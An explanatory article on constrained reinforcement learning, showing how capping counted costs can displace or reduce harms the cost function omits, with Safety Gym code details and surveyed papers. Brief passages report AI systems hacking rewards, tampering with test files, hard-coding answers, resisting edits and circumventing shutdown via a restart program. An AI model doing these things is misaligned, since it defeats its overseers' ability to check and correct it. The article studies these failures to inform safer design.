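# Harms outside an enumerated hazard list in cost-constrained agents

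## Constrained agents and the harms their costs name

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score for the result, and gradually shifts toward whatever scores well. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a count of unsafe events, and training must keep the total under a limit. Researchers apply the method to simulated robots, driving and the language models behind chatbots.

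The limit applies only to events that the agent's designers chose to count. If a delivery robot's designers count only collisions with people, the robot can scrape every door frame in the building and still record no harm. Limiting collisions might make the robot more careful in general, which would also protect the door frames. It might instead lead the robot to travel along the walls, where there are fewer people and more door frames. Which of these happens depends on the agent, the task and which events are counted.

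### States, rewards and returns

A wheeled robot has to cross a room to a goal, and a patch of lava lies on the straight line between them. (Lava is the field's usual stand-in for ground where a robot must not go.) The *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment: the positions of the robot, the lava and the goal, and the robot's speed. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as turning left or driving forward. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. It is now usually a neural network, and it may pick at random with set probabilities. After every action the robot receives a *reward*, here a small amount for each step toward the goal and a bonus for arriving. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, or episode. Many researchers shrink later rewards by a discount factor before adding them up.

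The return from a single episode depends partly on luck, so researchers judge a policy by its expected return, written J_r. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest J_r. In the room with the lava, an agent following that policy drives straight through the lava, because the reward doesn't penalize it.

Real robots have only sensor readings, not the full state. OpenAI's introductory text *Part 1* calls these readings *observations*, meaning partial descriptions of the state, which may omit information.

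### Cost and budget

The constrained Markov decision process, whose standard treatment is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, keeps all of this and adds a *cost function*, c. At each step c charges a number for unsafe events, separately from the reward. For the robot, let c be 1 on every step in the lava and 0 on every other step. Adding up the charges over an episode and averaging over luck gives the expected cost, J_c. The designer then chooses a *budget*, d, the most total cost that a policy may incur on average. The problem becomes:

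maximize J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

In a constrained Markov decision process, "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this kind of process as the standard way to write safety requirements into reinforcement learning. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) use the same form in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks, and describe it as the most widely adopted one.

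The budget applies to the average over episodes, so a policy can exceed it in some of them. With d = 25, a policy that stays out of the lava in nine episodes and spends 250 steps in it in the tenth is within budget. Ray and colleagues mention stricter constraints that limit the probability of a high total, the average over the worst few outcomes, or each state separately, but their own experiments use the plain average.

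The policy also gains nothing from reducing J_c further once it is below the budget d. Ray and colleagues consider this an advantage of the formalism because they think safety requirements generally have a level beyond which less of the bad thing no longer makes a system usefully safer. That is reasonable for the events included in the count, but the argument doesn't cover events outside it.

### The multiplier

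Most training algorithms do not handle the constraint directly. They turn it into a price. The *multiplier*, λ, is the price per unit of cost, and it combines the two goals in one expression, the Lagrangian:

J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

While λ stands still, the term λd is a constant, and the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step pays r − λc. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and correcting the price. If the policy is over budget, λ goes up. If it is under budget, λ comes down, though never below zero. In symbols, with a small step size η:

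new λ = max(0, λ + η (J_c − d))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the straight route has a return of 10 and a cost of 50, the detour has a return of 6 and no cost, the budget is 25 and η is 0.001. At first λ is 0, so lava carries no penalty and the robot goes straight. That is 25 over budget, so λ rises by 0.025. After two more rounds λ is 0.075, and the straight route is still worth 10 − 0.075 × 50 = 6.25, slightly more than the detour. The robot goes straight again and λ rises to 0.1, which lowers the straight route's value to 5. Now the robot takes the detour, its cost falls to zero, and λ drops back to 0.075. From then on the robot alternates between the two routes, and its average cost over those rounds equals the budget of 25.

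A neural network does not switch between routes this cleanly, but it does swing between them. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual update accumulates past violations, so λ overshoots and the agent keeps breaking the limit during training. They add damping terms borrowed from control engineering, but damping does not always keep the agent within the limit. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with a damped update on a goal-reaching task with a cost limit of 10, and the average cost at the end of training was about 27.

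### How a constraint differs from a fixed penalty

The older and simpler approach is to choose a fixed weight w before training and reward the agent with r − wc at each step. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, note that this is the multiplier method with the multiplier's step size set to zero. The formulas are nearly identical, but the designer chooses the weight in this approach and a limit on cost in the multiplier method.

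OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Under a fixed penalty, the designer sets the fine, and if trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be profitable despite the fines. Under a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

Choosing a good penalty weight by hand is hard because, as Ray and colleagues observe, no formula gives the weight that will produce the safety level a designer wants. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured this difficulty on a navigation task. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. Roy and colleagues tried seven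 values for each weight. With only the marker and lava requirements, 2 of 49 training runs produced a policy that met both and still did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs did.

The CRAX results support the same conclusion. Across all difficulty levels, subtracting cost at a fixed weight kept agents within budget in 50% of environments, compared with 96% for the standard multiplier method, but the multiplier method's higher rate came with low reward.

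Sometimes no fixed weight singles out the best policy within budget. In the two-route example, that policy takes each route half the time, for a return of 8 and a cost of 25. Any weight below 0.08 makes the robot always go straight, and any weight above it makes the robot always go round. At exactly 0.08, every mixture of the two routes scores the same. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a 2020 post, shows more generally that the best constrained policy may have to randomize, and that freezing the multiplier at its ideal value does not recover that policy.

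Ramirez and colleagues give an example that can be checked by hand. The problem is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. Minimizing cos x + w sin x instead gives x = π/2 for every w below 1, which violates the limit. Every w above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies the limit by more than necessary and makes cos x as large as possible.

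Fixed penalties can still be appropriate. Ramirez and colleagues accept them where the quantity is a soft preference rather than a requirement, and they concede that a constraint satisfied in training can fail on new data. A paper with "constrained" in its title may also use a fixed penalty. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), for instance, describes a method whose multiplier never changes.

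Neither approach penalizes the agent for harms that c doesn't count, because λ and w both multiply c. Where c is zero, the penalty is zero, however large λ or w is.

### Listed and unlisted harm

The cost function c can assign any number to any action in any state, so the mathematics does not limit which harms it can penalize. Ray and colleagues call the range of constraints it can express "quite vast". Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward function can make any fixed, non-random policy the best one, but generally cannot reproduce a whole ranking of policies when the ranking is risk-averse, contains a threshold, or depends on what the agent *could* have done ("always be able to return to the start"). Those results concern the form of a preference, so a cost function can still penalize broken vases or frightened pedestrians.

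The gap comes from what designers write down as a cost. They usually write an *indicator*, which equals 1 when a named event occurs and 0 otherwise. Indicators are the default in Safety Gym, the collection of simulated robot arenas that Ray and colleagues built, and in their experiments a single indicator covers every kind of unsafe contact. CRAX has a somewhat wider range of costs. They cover entering or hitting hazards, exceeding a speed, rising above a height, touching the ground with a forbidden limb and leaving a permitted area. Some grow with the size of the violation, but all are still tied to named events. In the CRAX task where a robot pushes a block to a goal, the robot incurs a cost for touching a hazard but none when the block passes through one.

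Roy and colleagues show that an indicator cost makes the budget an easily understood rate. A requirement to stay off the lava 99% of the time becomes a budget of 0.01 per step, with no tuning. However, indicator costs are crude, since they treat a graze and a crash the same and assign no cost to an event that isn't named.

*Listed harm* is damage that the cost function counts. *Unlisted harm* is damage that people care about but the cost function does not count. If u measures the unlisted harm at each step, J_u is its expected total under a policy, analogous to J_c. J_u appears in neither the objective nor the constraint, so its value after training is a by-product. Tightening d may raise J_u, which is called *displacement*, or lower it, which is called *spread of caution*.

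Ray and colleagues acknowledge that hand-written specifications can fail by omitting unsafe behaviors. They suggest learning cost functions from human data, reasoning that a rule such as not striking people should carry over from one task to the next. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), both the cost function and the budget are unknown, and the algorithm has to infer them from people's preferences. The harms covered then depend on the data instead of the designer's code, and the algorithm has no obvious way to learn about a harm that never came up in the comparisons people made.

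### Three ways a harm can be missing

An agent's sensors may not register a harm. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), an agent dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. An agent's model of the world may contain only what its task needs, and if the model omits the rug, no cost defined over the modeled state can penalize the dirt. The paper's remedy is to leave the agent unchanged and have a designer rearrange its surroundings. In a simulator, however, the code that computes the cost often has access to the full state, while the agent has only its observations. The cost can then list a harm the agent cannot see, such as the dirty rug, but the agent can respond only in blunt ways, such as avoiding that side of the room.

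An agent's sensors can register a harm that its cost function c leaves out. For example, a robot's camera picks up a vase and the policy network receives the pixels, but c has a term for lava and none for vases. One Safety Gym task includes such a vase by design, and the robot incurs no cost for hitting it. Adding the missing term is easy once somebody decides to do it, since the measurement already exists. Even without that term, the harm may stay low for reasons unrelated to safety. If hitting the vase slows the robot down, the reward alone will train it to steer around.

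Some harms have no assigned cost because nobody thought of them. For example, the robot's tires may leave a film on the floor that causes the next person to slip. Even if a sensor picks up the film, no one is looking for it, so a safety test that reports J_c will show no problem. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) treats some such incompleteness as inevitable in any model of a complex real setting, whether handwritten or learned.

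Experiments can only simulate harms that nobody anticipated, because a researcher who measures an unlisted harm has already thought of it. The best available test is to choose a known harm, leave it out of the cost function, and see what the agent does.

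## How limiting listed harm can raise or lower unlisted harm

Two small examples, both with invented numbers, show how displacement and spread of caution come about.

### A robot with three routes

A robot has to cross a room and can take one of three routes. Route A runs through a hazard zone, and the cost function assigns a cost of 1 to crossing it. Route B runs through a narrow gap where the robot knocks over a vase, and the cost function has no term for vases. Route C is a long detour where the robot damages nothing.

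| Route | Reward | Listed cost | Unlisted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (hazard) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| B (vase) | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| C (detour) | 7 | 0 | 0 |

With no constraint, the robot takes A, which has the highest reward. A budget of 0 rules out A, so the robot takes B, the best remaining route. On B, it stays out of the hazard zone but breaks the vase.

With a budget of 0.5, the best policy picks A or B with equal probability. Its expected return is 9.5, its expected listed cost is 0.5, and it breaks the vase half the time. For any budget d between 0 and 1, the best policy takes A with probability d and B otherwise, so J_u = 1 − d. Displacement is complete here, because each hazard crossing that the budget prevents is replaced by one broken vase.

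Raising the penalty on listed harm doesn't help. With a penalty multiplier of λ, route A is worth 10 − λ, route B is worth 9 and route C is worth 7. The robot takes A when λ is below 1 and B when λ is above 1. It never takes C, because λ affects neither B nor C, and B is always worth 2 more than C. If a designer starts with a budget of 0.5, notices the broken vases and tightens the budget, the robot will break more vases.

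Including the vase in the cost function does help. If breaking it also has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0, C is the only route allowed. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost instead of a fixed budget, A is worth 10 − λ and B is worth 9 − λ, and the agent chooses C once λ exceeds 3. It never chooses B, which has the same cost as A and a lower reward.

Displacement can leave people better off. Suppose they would give up h units of reward to keep the robot out of the hazard zone and v units to save the vase. Route A is then worth 10 − h to them and route B is worth 9 − v, so the budget of 0 leaves them worse off only if v is greater than h − 1. If children play in the hazard zone, h might be 100 and v might be 3. Route B is then far better than route A, although the detour would be slightly better still.

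### A robot with two speeds

Now suppose the robot has only one route and chooses how fast to drive. Driving fast earns 10, with an average of 4 hazard contacts and 2 vase contacts. Driving slowly earns 8, with an average of 1 hazard contact and 0.5 vase contacts. The cost function again counts only hazard contacts.

With no constraint, the robot drives fast. With a budget of 1, it drives slowly, and hazard contacts fall from 4 to 1. Vase contacts also fall, from 2 to 0.5, even though the cost function doesn't include vases, which is an example of spread of caution. For budgets d between 1 and 4, the best policy mixes the two speeds and the number of vase contacts is J_u = d/2, so lowering the budget by one hazard contact also prevents half a vase contact.

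The robot's objective gives no weight to vases in either example, but the robot has different options in each. In one example, speed causes contact with both hazards and vases, so slowing down to avoid hazards also protects the vases. In the other, the room has three routes, and the quickest way around the hazard goes through the vase.

### The general condition

When a budget tightens, the agent has to give up some reward to reduce its listed cost, and it does so as cheaply as it can. Moving from option X to option Y costs

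(r_X − r_Y) / (c_X − c_Y)

in reward per unit of listed cost removed. From route A, moving to B costs 1 per unit and moving to C costs 3, so the robot moves to B. Meanwhile unlisted harm changes by

(u_Y − u_X) / (c_X − c_Y)

per unit of listed cost removed. This is +1 in the room with three routes and −0.5 in the speed example. A positive number means displacement and a negative number means spread of caution. So the outcome depends on whether the cheapest way to reduce listed cost raises or lowers unlisted harm. The agent minimizes the first ratio, and u does not appear in it.

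Tightening the budget can lower unlisted harm at first and then raise it. Suppose the robot with two speeds has a third option, a corridor with no hazards but with vases along both walls, where it earns 7 and has 3 vase contacts. Tightening the budget from 4 to 1 still cuts vase contacts from 2 to 0.5. Tightening it from 1 to 0 makes the robot take the corridor, which raises vase contacts to 3, more than with no limit. A designer who tested only budgets of 1 and above would conclude that tightening the budget reduces unlisted harm.

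Economists have studied a similar condition in employees with several duties. They use principal–agent theory, which covers how one party (the principal) sets incentives for another (the agent) who acts on its behalf. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) summarizes this work, in which tasks are *substitutes* when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and *complements* when it lowers that cost. Avoiding hazards and sparing vases are substitutes in the room with three routes and complements in the speed example.

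### Nearest unblocked strategies

In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that designers of capable agents should expect something like route B. When designers see an agent heading for a bad option X, they add a *patch*, which is a penalty or restriction that covers X. The agent's search then settles on the *nearest unblocked strategy*, X′, which is the option most like X that the patch doesn't cover.

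Yudkowsky describes an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official schedule, and it looks into inventing a new one. They penalize forcible drugging by the AI, and it plans to build a separate machine to do the job, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. After one more patch, it goes back to helping with the garbage and all seems well. Eventually it becomes capable enough to resist further edits, and it finds that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

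The argument has three preconditions. First, the agent must search for options that score well on some criterion, so that when one is forbidden, the search can find another that scores well for the same reason. Second, the domain must be too complex for anyone to list every option that works like the forbidden one. Yudkowsky contrasts this with tic-tac-toe, where a designer who forbids the center square can check all the others and confirm that none of them works like the center. Third, the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value in the domain. Chess is too complicated for people to identify every good move, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to patch how it evaluates positions.

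A related Arbital entry, *Patch resistance*, calls a problem *patch-resistant* if most simple fixes will only make it reappear somewhere else. Such a problem may still be solvable. The entry gives two causes of patch resistance. The first is that some behaviors are useful for almost any goal, so blocking one version leaves the reason for it in place. For example, an AI penalized for deleting its shutdown code can instead write a program that restarts it after shutdown. The second is that what people value is complex. A system that can prove several very hard theorems can probably prove others without further help, but if values consist of many independent parts, getting one part right does little for the rest.

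The room with three routes fits the argument only in part. The robot searches for the highest-scoring route and moves to a harmful neighbor when the designers block A, but the room is easy to survey and one patch for the vase solves the problem. A real building might have a route worth 8.5 that crosses a power cable and one worth 8 that blocks a fire door. Each patch would then move the robot to the next harmful route. The designers would have to keep patching until the cost function covered every harmful route that earns more than the best harmless one. Raising the reward for that harmless route would shorten the list of routes left to patch just as well as adding patches would.

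In the speed example, the nearest unblocked strategy is slow driving, which causes less listed and unlisted harm. Yudkowsky's argument implies that the agent will move to a nearby strategy, but not that this strategy will be harmful. It will be harmful if the harm comes from the same property that made the original option score well. Heroin's substitutes are harmful because, like heroin, they score well by producing intense pleasure while sacrificing everything else in a person's life. Hazard contacts, however, are only a by-product of speed and add nothing to the robot's score.

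Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, ran this kind of patching loop on language models. They built 72 simulated rule systems, some based on real regulations with later amendments removed, and used reinforcement learning to train a model to score well under each. Whenever the model found a loophole, they wrote a rule against it and added the rule to the model's instructions. In five of the systems, they continued for 100 rounds. Scores mostly peaked early, but new loopholes kept accumulating throughout, and some later strategies used the same mechanism as earlier ones while complying with the wording of the patches. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model found overall.

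That is good evidence of patch resistance where rules are complicated and written in ordinary language. The training also encouraged it by giving extra reward to strategies that obeyed every existing patch and beat the previous best score. An agent in a constrained task gets no such bonus for novelty, but it can still exploit a gap close to its usual behavior, as when a simulated car bypasses a red-light penalty.

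Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Yudkowsky's entry. He thought people were unlikely to build systems that maximize one thing and rule out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because that approach "looks totally doomed". He took Yudkowsky's argument as a reason to avoid designs with an explicit goal, and suggested that many researchers who dismiss the problem may have other designs in mind. Yudkowsky replied that they might disagree about whether advanced agents will search for a maximum over a rich space. He expected that even agents trained on human approval would do so. Whether or not advanced agents work this way, constrained reinforcement learning has the form that Christiano thought people would avoid.

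Yudkowsky concludes that designers should let an agent work within a conservative set of approved strategies instead of allowing everything except a list of forbidden ones. This whitelist solves the problem in the room with three routes, since a designer who approves only C gets C. But the agent can no longer find good routes that the designer didn't think of, and finding such routes is often the reason for using a learning agent.

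### Learning the rule behind the patches

Another option is to have the agent treat the patches as examples of a more general rule, as Stuart Armstrong proposed in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. He imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid breaking white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and it breaks a red one. Armstrong suggests that the robot should instead infer from what the patches have in common that it shouldn't break vases.

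Armstrong points out that an agent has to generalize even to follow one patch, because a ban on breaking white vases has to hold in every room and every kind of light. A robot that can recognize a white vase in dim light may be close to recognizing a blue one. In his harder example, the agent has patches against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people. He hopes that it could infer from these that it shouldn't imprison small children, but he leaves open whether enough examples would make that possible, and whether the agent might instead learn to manipulate the people giving the examples.

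Commenters on the post disagreed about how hard this would be. One argued that neural networks tend to learn simple, smooth functions first, so a network would learn "don't break vases" more readily than a rule that protects only white vases. Another answered that this works only when the rule people want is the simple one. If humans reward an agent by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the reward is that it comes from button presses, and an agent that learns this will try to control the button. Armstrong agreed with the reply and added that he no longer really agreed with his own post. A third commenter thought the sequence of patches was unrealistic, since a child scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking other vases is allowed. Armstrong said the patches were only illustrations.

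*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that penalizing one kind of cheating in a language model also reduced another kind that the penalty didn't cover. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code and could cheat by editing the files that defined the puzzle or checked the answer. In some training runs, Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for solutions that passed by such tampering. They then gave the model ordinary programming problems from two benchmarks, where it could cheat by writing the expected answers to the visible tests straight into the program. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated fell from 0.38 without the penalty to 0.15 with it on one benchmark, and from 0.14 to 0.03 on the other.

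Part of this effect is that the penalty prevents damage the training would otherwise have done. Before training, the model cheated on the first benchmark at a rate of 0.03. The rate rose to 0.38 after the model learned from a teacher model whose examples included a little cheating and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded tampering. The penalty prevented most of that rise. Khalifa and colleagues think their models generalize a disposition to exploit the reward, rather than a particular technique. If so, penalizing one technique can protect against others, because training that never rewards that technique doesn't build up the disposition. The mechanism is different in the speed example, where the robot learns nothing general and just drives more slowly.

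Yudkowsky argues that human values have too many independent dimensions for a set of labeled examples to cover. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a mathematical version of this argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They accept that designers can usually patch any one failure once they have found it, but argue that the number of possible failures makes the problem difficult. In their model, a very capable agent knows how its environment works and maximizes a fixed objective that only approximates what the designer wants. They prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences the objective must contain to keep results above a safety threshold. Roughly, the bound is the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of backup outcomes needed in case the agent can't reach the others. They suggest that a coding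 agent could require millions or billions of outcomes, at perhaps a terabyte each.

Marklund and colleagues also allow for generalization. They group outcomes into clusters and assume that the agent generalizes perfectly within a cluster and not at all between clusters. The bound keeps the same form, and they argue that it can still be enormous. In Armstrong's terms, the assumption lets the robot generalize from white vases to all vases, but prevents it from learning anything about children from vases and cats. The theorem therefore shows how much generalization between clusters matters, but can't show that an agent will fail at it.

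### Objectives that leave attributes out

The best-known theorem about incomplete objectives comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, such as clean floors and unbroken vases, and a higher value of each is better. The robot's objective, called the *proxy*, mentions only some of them. The main result depends on the following assumptions:

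- Resources are limited. A world state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises strictly with every attribute, so having more of anything uses something up.
- The human's utility U rises strictly with every attribute.
- The proxy rises strictly with every attribute that it mentions, and ignores the others.
- The robot optimizes completely. It pushes the proxy to its highest possible value, or upward without limit if there is no highest value.
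- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall very low before it reaches its minimum.
- For any level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

A preliminary theorem shows that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy doesn't mention ends at its minimum. If one of these attributes were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy does mention. This would increase the proxy score, so the state could not have been final.

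The proof of the main theorem uses the same exchange to show that utility can end up arbitrarily low. For any utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set. Moving a little from an unmentioned attribute to a mentioned one in that state raises the proxy score, and the result is still possible as long as the unmentioned attribute has room to fall. The new state scores higher than every state in the set, so it must lie outside the set and have utility below u. A robot that optimizes the proxy completely will therefore also end up with utility below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if compactness fails, some proxy exists for which the robot can reach ever higher scores without utility staying low.

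"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1. When the system starts with high diversity and well-being, utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The loss is limited here because the omitted attributes end at zero, and it could be arbitrarily large only if they could fall much further.

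*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reaches a milder conclusion from the economics of multi-task work. Its agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which an evaluator measures. The agent partly shares its principal's goals and partly follows the evaluation. The paper proves that the agent puts less effort into the unmeasured dimensions than would be ideal. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, the agent has 10 units of effort, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The ideal split is 5 and 5. If the evaluation leads the agent to give the measured dimension its full weight, but the agent gives the unmeasured one only half the weight it should, the split is 8 and 2.

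Wang and Huang assume that effort on one dimension does not help with any other. When total effort is fixed, more effort on a measured dimension then leaves less for the rest, so displacement is almost inevitable. The assumption that effort helps only one dimension fails in the speed example, because slowing down helps with both.

### The proposed remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two remedies and a combination of them. One is to make the robot keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain in utility. They acknowledge that this is difficult in practice, because the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

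The other remedy is for the human to keep watch and replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing. The robot might destroy much of an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one, so the human does best to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot wastes nothing. The human then lists the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Utility is guaranteed to rise as long as the robot stays close to its starting state, so the human must update the list before the robot moves too far.

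Combining the remedies works best. In each round, the proxy includes only the attributes that are most and least valuable at the margin, and the robot leaves everything else unchanged. Repeating this leads to the best possible state. This requires the human to know how much each attribute matters at every step, including those not on the current list. The method therefore suits attributes that are hard to put into an objective all at once, but it doesn't help with harms that no one has thought of.

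Marklund and colleagues prove that penalizing an agent for moving far from a default policy can also help, even when that policy is chosen with no information about the agent's surroundings or the designer's wishes. Under a mild condition, some proxy and some penalty strength do better than the default policy alone, however little the proxy reveals about what the designer wants. The result doesn't show which proxy or penalty strength to use.

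### Constrained agents with tasks that saturate

A task *saturates* if, past some point, nothing the agent does can raise its reward. Suppose a robot earns a bonus for reaching a goal and nothing afterwards. Several of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions then fail. Their exchange works only if damaging an unmentioned attribute yields more of a mentioned one, and a robot that has reached its goal has nothing left to gain. Listed cost also saturates, since the robot gains nothing by lowering it below the budget. An intact vase in a corner uses no resource that the robot needs, so C doesn't rise strictly with every attribute. The vase can break only once, which limits the damage. And training a neural network rarely finds the exact optimum that complete optimization requires.

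Without these assumptions, the theorem no longer implies that unlisted harm will grow without limit, but the robot can still break the vase. In the room with three routes, every route ends at the goal, but the reward favors shorter routes, so breaking the vase adds 2 to the reward. Any reward for speed has this effect, as does a discount factor. Even with no reward for speed, a saturated task only removes the incentive to do harm. If two routes reach the goal within budget and only one breaks a vase, the robot has no reason to prefer the route that leaves it intact.

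Designers also choose whether a task saturates. A delivery robot's task saturates if the robot has a fixed daily round, but not if it earns a reward for every extra parcel. In the second case, the robot earns a little more reward each time it scrapes a door frame to save time, and the exchange in the proof can repeat all day.

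## Safety Gym: costs for named objects, and objects that cost nothing

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 so that researchers could compare constrained agents on the same tasks. Some of those tasks contain an object that the robot can sense and hit without incurring any cost, which makes them convenient for looking for unlisted harm.

In every task, a simulated robot moves around a cluttered arena. Ray and colleagues supplied three robots. Point slides across the floor, with one motor for turning and another for driving. Car has two wheels with separate motors, and Doggo walks on four legs. The three tasks are Goal (reach a marked circle), Button (press whichever button lights up) and Push (push a box into a marked circle). Each robot can do each task at three levels. Level 0 has nothing to avoid, level 1 has some unsafe objects, and level 2 has many. This makes 27 environments,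 and the 18 at levels 1 and 2 have a cost.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the objects start in new random places each time. The robot earns reward for progress toward the goal and a bonus for reaching it, and then a new goal appears. The robot can therefore keep earning reward until the episode ends, and it can use any time it saves by clipping an object to pursue the next goal.

### How a contact becomes a cost

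Safety Gym has five kinds of unsafe object:

| Object | Description | What incurs a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor that the robot can drive through | Being inside it |
| Vase | A small, light block | Touching it or making it move |
| Pillar | A rigid, fixed obstacle | Touching it |
| Button | One of several in the Button task | Pressing the wrong one |
| Gremlin | A block that travels in a circle | Touching it |

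A designer turns the cost on or off separately for each kind of object. In *engine.py*, the file that builds the arenas, all five switches are off by default. A lightly modified copy of that file in zifanwu's *CAL* (2024), the code for a later training algorithm, shows how the cost is calculated. At each step, the physics simulator lists every pair of objects in contact. If the vase switch is on, the code adds 1 to the vase cost for each pair that consists of a vase and part of the robot. It treats pillars, wrong buttons and gremlins the same way. For hazards, it checks whether the robot's position is inside a circle. It then adds up the costs and replaces any positive total with 1.

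The environment also reports a separate cost for each kind of object, so a designer could set a budget for each. Ray and colleagues used only the merged signal in their experiments. In that signal, a step inside a hazard already costs 1, so hitting a vase on the same step adds nothing, even though vases are on the list of harms.

The code also counts only the robot's own contacts. If the robot rams its box into a pillar, the code adds no cost, even at level 2, where touching a pillar has a cost. The box can also cross hazards without adding cost, like the block in CRAX.

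The designer can set three costs for vases. By default, *engine.py* sets the cost for contact to 1 per step, the cost for a moving vase to 1 per meter per second, and the cost for a vase's distance from its starting place to 0. The robot therefore incurs a cost while it is pushing a vase and while the vase is still sliding, but none once the vase has come to rest, even if it is far from where it started.

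These defaults greatly affect the total cost. Suppose the robot knocks a vase aside at step 100, and the contact and sliding last 10 steps. The cost is 10. If the third charge were on, every remaining step would also cost 1, for a total of about 900, which is 36 times the budget of 25 that Ray and colleagues used. For vases, the default cost counts only the steps the robot spends disturbing them, so it leaves out any lasting change to the room. Penalties such as those tested in the game SafeLife address lasting change.

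### The free vase and the free pillar

At level 1, the robot can hit the one vase in the Goal task and the one pillar in the Push task without incurring a cost. Each task can be run with three robots, so this applies to 6 of the 18 environments that have a cost. Ray and colleagues also recommend a smaller set of six environments for researchers with limited computing power. Four of those six contain a vase or pillar that carries no cost: Goal at level 1 with each of the three robots, and Push at level 1 with the Point robot.

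The robot can sense both the vase and the pillar. The documentation of *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor built on the original suite, shows this most clearly. Its robots use a simulated lidar that divides the surroundings into 16 sectors and gives a reading between 0 and 1 for each, higher when an object is closer. According to the *Goal* page, the level 1 robot has 16 readings each for the goal, hazards and vases. The same page lists the cost of the vase as "nothing". The *Push* page has the same arrangement for the pillar.

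Adding the missing cost takes one change. In the code on Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* page, the vase's `is_constrained` setting is false at level 1 and true at level 2.

The zero-cost objects may keep the two levels compatible. The Goal robot has 48 lidar readings at both levels, so a network trained at level 1 can run at level 2 without changes to its inputs. Ray and colleagues suggest pairing the two levels to study how quickly an agent adapts when the safety requirements change.

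Users can also easily create cost-free objects by accident. The Safety Gym instructions for building a custom arena, in a copy on Ecosyste.ms, give an example with four hazards and four vases. The robot senses both, but only the hazards have a cost. In Safety-Gymnasium, a new object is by default visible to the lidar and adds no cost when hit.

A pillar stops the robot but a vase hardly gets in its way, and this difference matters for unlisted harm. Because pillars stop the robot, the reward alone discourages hitting them, and a low number of pillar contacts would be little evidence of caution. With the default settings, a vase has the same density as the box in the Push task and half the width, so it weighs an eighth as much. Robots can push that box across the arena, so they can certainly push a vase.

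### What the baseline results measure

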